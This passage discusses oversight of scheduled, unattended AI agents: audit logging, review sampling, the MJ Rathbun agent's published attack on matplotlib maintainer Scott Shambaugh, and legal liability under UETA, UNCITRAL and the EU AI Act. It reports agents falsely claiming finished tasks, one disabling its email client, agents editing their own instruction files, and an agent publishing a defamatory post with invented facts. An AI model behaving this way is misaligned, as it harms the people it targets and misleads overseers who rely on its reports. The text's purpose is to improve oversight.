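The agent's summary might be "Ordered paper from the cheaper supplier", which would leave the owner unaware that the agent had asked her anything. The harness should write the record, because a model's account of its own work can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task but the state of the system contradicted the report. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. The supplier's confirmation is better evidence of an order than the agent's report that it placed one.

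If an unattended agent runs at 2:04 and picks the cheaper supplier, the schedule explains why it was running but not why it picked that supplier. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction about AI companions, where code gives the model an occasion to act and the model decides what to do. To prevent a repeat, a reviewer has to know whether to change the schedule or the way the model chooses.

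Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's external commitments must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them. For the paper order, that means linking to the exact version of the owner's instruction, since she may edit it later. If the instruction turns out to be wrong, she can use the same link to find every other order that relied on it.

A full record is a privacy risk because it could include every customer email the agent has read. The harness could save prices and stock counts in full but keep only a reference to each email, and delete old entries after a few months. It should also store the record where the agent can't edit it. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

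### Runs that report nothing to do

An agent may report that it had nothing to do because the inbox was empty, because its login had expired and the search returned no results, or because it didn't recognise an urgent email. Most heartbeats end with this report, so leaving them out of the review would save a lot of time, but the reviewer would miss the last two kinds of failure.

If an office has 180 such runs a day and the agent misses something in 2% of them, there are three or four misses a day. A reviewer who compares nine of the runs with the inbox each day has about a 17% chance of finding a miss that day and a 72% chance over a week. If she finds none in 30 days, the true rate is probably below about 1.1%. She can make this comparison only if the record shows what the agent searched and how many items the search returned. A quicker test for broken logins is to send the inbox a harmless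 dummy message that the agent should flag.

A run that never started may leave no record. The harness should therefore make an entry every time a run is due, so that reviewers can see which runs were missed.

### How much one person can review

An office with 20 schedules, each running ten times a day, produces 200 runs a day. Reading them all at two minutes each takes 6 hours 40 minutes, most of one employee's working day, and two minutes is short for a run with dozens of tool calls. The reviewer is also likely to pay less attention to the 150th uneventful run than to the first, much as people stop reading permission prompts.

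| Method | Time a day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 6 hours 40 minutes | Mistakes that a tired reviewer skims past |
| Review a random tenth | 40 minutes | Nine out of ten one-off mistakes |
| Review exceptions, here eight runs at five minutes each | 40 minutes | Anything the rules didn't anticipate, including runs that should have acted and didn't |

Sampling works best on faults that repeat. If one schedule goes wrong every time it runs, ten of the day's 200 runs are bad, and a random sample of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one. A sample of one run from each of the 20 schedules is the same size and is certain to include a bad run. Either method would probably miss a single disastrous email, which has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample.

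Reviewing exceptions is better for rare, serious actions. The harness could mark every run in which the agent paid someone, wrote to an outsider, deleted something or asked a question that timed out. Asking the agent to flag its own doubtful runs would be less reliable. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

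A reasonable compromise is to review all the exceptions and check one ordinary run from each schedule every week. Over a five-day week that adds four runs a day, for a total of 48 minutes. An office that can't spare that time should probably run fewer schedules. Even perfect review happens after the run, so it can't replace approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

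An agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the submission, and on 11 February 2026 the agent published an attack on him. According to *The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary from the Berlin research institute HIIG, matplotlib requires a human contact who can take responsibility for each change, and the agent's submission had none.

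The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it from the closed submission. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described this as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. He later reported that the post contained invented facts and that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent.

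The agent also published a log of its work, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which lists the commands the agent ran, a web address it had to correct and a plan to monitor whether Shambaugh responded. The log doesn't show whether a schedule or a message from a person started the run, or what instruction permitted a public attack.

For days, outsiders could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that its owner could just as easily have told it to. Shambaugh used the account's activity data to show that the account had operated day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence of automation, but the operator could still have sent an instruction during those hours.

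The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces. They had told the agent to create scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and responding to comments, and to manage the reminders itself. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

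Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He sets out the evidence for all three.

If the account is accurate, scheduled running gave the agent regular opportunities to discover the rejection while nobody was supervising it. The instruction not to ask removed a chance for the operator to hear about the attack in advance. Neither explains the hostility, and the agent's personality file seems a more direct cause, since it included "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". The operator did not know when some of the file's lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file. An agent with the same file could have written the same post in response to a person's message.

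Running the agent unattended probably mattered more to what happened afterwards. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. Four days later, on 15 February, Rathbun's *The Complexity of Community* (2026) described a routine for checking all the agent's open submissions and reading new comments, so the agent was still monitoring other people's projects.

The operator had the best chance of stopping the attack. They could have required approval for public posts, deleted this post, or switched the agent off. Instead, they had told the agent to blog frequently so that they could read the blog rather than receive messages. As a result, the attack became public at the same moment the operator could first review it, which a private log would have avoided.

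Others had less control than the operator. OpenClaw's developers could have made public posts require approval by default. GitHub, which hosted the agent's site, could have taken the post down, though Shambaugh asked it to keep the account as a public record. The model providers could not easily notice a pattern, because the operator switched between several of them so that none would see everything the agent did. Shambaugh could only publish a reply and ask the operator to shut the agent down. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which begins, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

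### Contracts that no person has read

The clearest legal rules on unattended software concern contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The shop owner's order for paper can therefore result in a valid contract even though she was asleep. Under the Act's official comments, the program is a tool of the person who uses it, but courts may adapt if programs come to act autonomously.

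Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose the owner orders from a supplier's automated website and types 100 boxes instead of 10. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the effect of the order, provided she reports the mistake promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them.

She may have less protection if her own agent enters 100. The rule covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here her own agent made the error. She would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which section 10 leaves in place. This seems a poor fit for consumer agents, since someone who delegates the typing is less able to catch a slip than someone who does it herself.

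The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For example, a supplier that receives an order for 10,000 boxes from a corner shop should suspect a mistake. If the agent chose a brand its owner dislikes, the supplier has no reason to suspect anything, and the owner is bound by the order. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

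These rules allocate losses between a buyer and a seller, so they wouldn't help Shambaugh, who never had a contract with anyone. But courts have also resisted the idea that software can answer for itself in cases that don't involve contract formation. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The law firm Bennett Jones, in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, cites that ruling and argues that the more discretion an agent has to gather information and publish, the harder it will be for whoever controls it to claim a passive role. On that view, the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would count against the operator.

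### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

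The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, as well as safety components of certain products. An agent that screens job applications overnight would probably be covered, but the shop's stock agent wouldn't. MJ Rathbun's work on chart software isn't a listed use either, and the Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

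HIIG classes OpenClaw agents as general-purpose AI models, whose providers have separate duties under the Act. That seems mistaken, because OpenClaw is a harness that calls models made by other companies, and those companies would have the duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to watch every run. But if an agent sends rejection letters at three in the morning, when nobody is available to stop it, reading the log at nine is hardly effective oversight. A recruiter could let the agent sort applications overnight but have it send no decisions until someone arrives to review them.

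Employers have longer to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties than the original Act allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Who should answer for an action taken on silence

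Three parties could be responsible: the user the agent works for, the deployer who starts it and gives it access, and the maker of the software. An employee may be the user while her employer is the deployer. MJ Rathbun's operator was both user and deployer. There may also be more than one maker, since different firms can supply the harness and the model.

Suppose an agent puts the payment page on the live site after its question about where to deploy goes unanswered. The case against the user depends on three premises:

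1. She chose to use the agent and benefits from its work.
2. She could have prevented the deployment by answering.
3. She knew that if she said nothing, the agent would choose.

The first premise is usually true, but if it were enough by itself, she would be responsible for every defect in the software. The second is false if she was asleep or had only a minute to respond. The third is the most important, and as with consent, it depends on whether she knew about the timer. If she set the timer herself for such questions, she also has a much weaker objection to the second premise, because she chose the deadline.

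The deployer's responsibility rests on its control over the agent, not on anyone's silence. The deployer decides what the agent can reach, which actions need approval and whether anyone reviews the runs, and it can switch the agent off. Customers who lose money through the live payment page had no say in these decisions, so they should be able to claim from the deployer without first proving who set the timer. In his reply on GitHub, Shambaugh likewise placed responsibility for an agent's conduct on whoever deployed it.

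One objection is that a deployer can't predict what a language model will do. HIIG calls this a "responsibility gap" and suggests that when no human decided what an agent would say, the law might hold someone responsible for the system that produced the statement. That seems right, because the operator could foresee that an agent told to have strong opinions and publish without asking might eventually harm someone, even without foreseeing an attack on Shambaugh in particular.

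Shambaugh quotes a different objection, posted from the agent's own account, that an operator can't discipline an agent the way a manager disciplines an employee. But the operator can remove the agent's permissions or turn it off at once, which is more control than most managers have over employees.

The maker should be held responsible when it chose to have the agent act on a user's silence. The strongest example is a timer added in an update without notice, like the one in Claude Code 2.1.198. The maker chose the default, users had no fair chance to refuse it, and one change by the maker could protect all of them. The case for holding the maker responsible is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. A maker that ships the timer switched off and explains it clearly has left the decision to the user or deployer.

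Makers might respond to such liability by removing timers, which would bring back the stalled overnight jobs. They would have less reason to do so if liability covered only undisclosed or unreasonable defaults. A deployer that has compensated its customers could then recover the money from the maker when such a default caused the loss. The maker's terms may prevent this, and Bennett Jones advises companies offering AI tools to check whether their contracts limit or exclude liability.

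To hold somebody responsible for an unattended run, an injured person must first be able to identify them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun as unknown, and Shambaugh has called for rules that make agents traceable to their owners. A user can seldom prove that she never saw a question, but the harness can log when it displayed the question, whether anyone opened it, and what happened when the time ran out. If the company that controls the harness kept no such log, it seems fair to resolve the doubt against that company.
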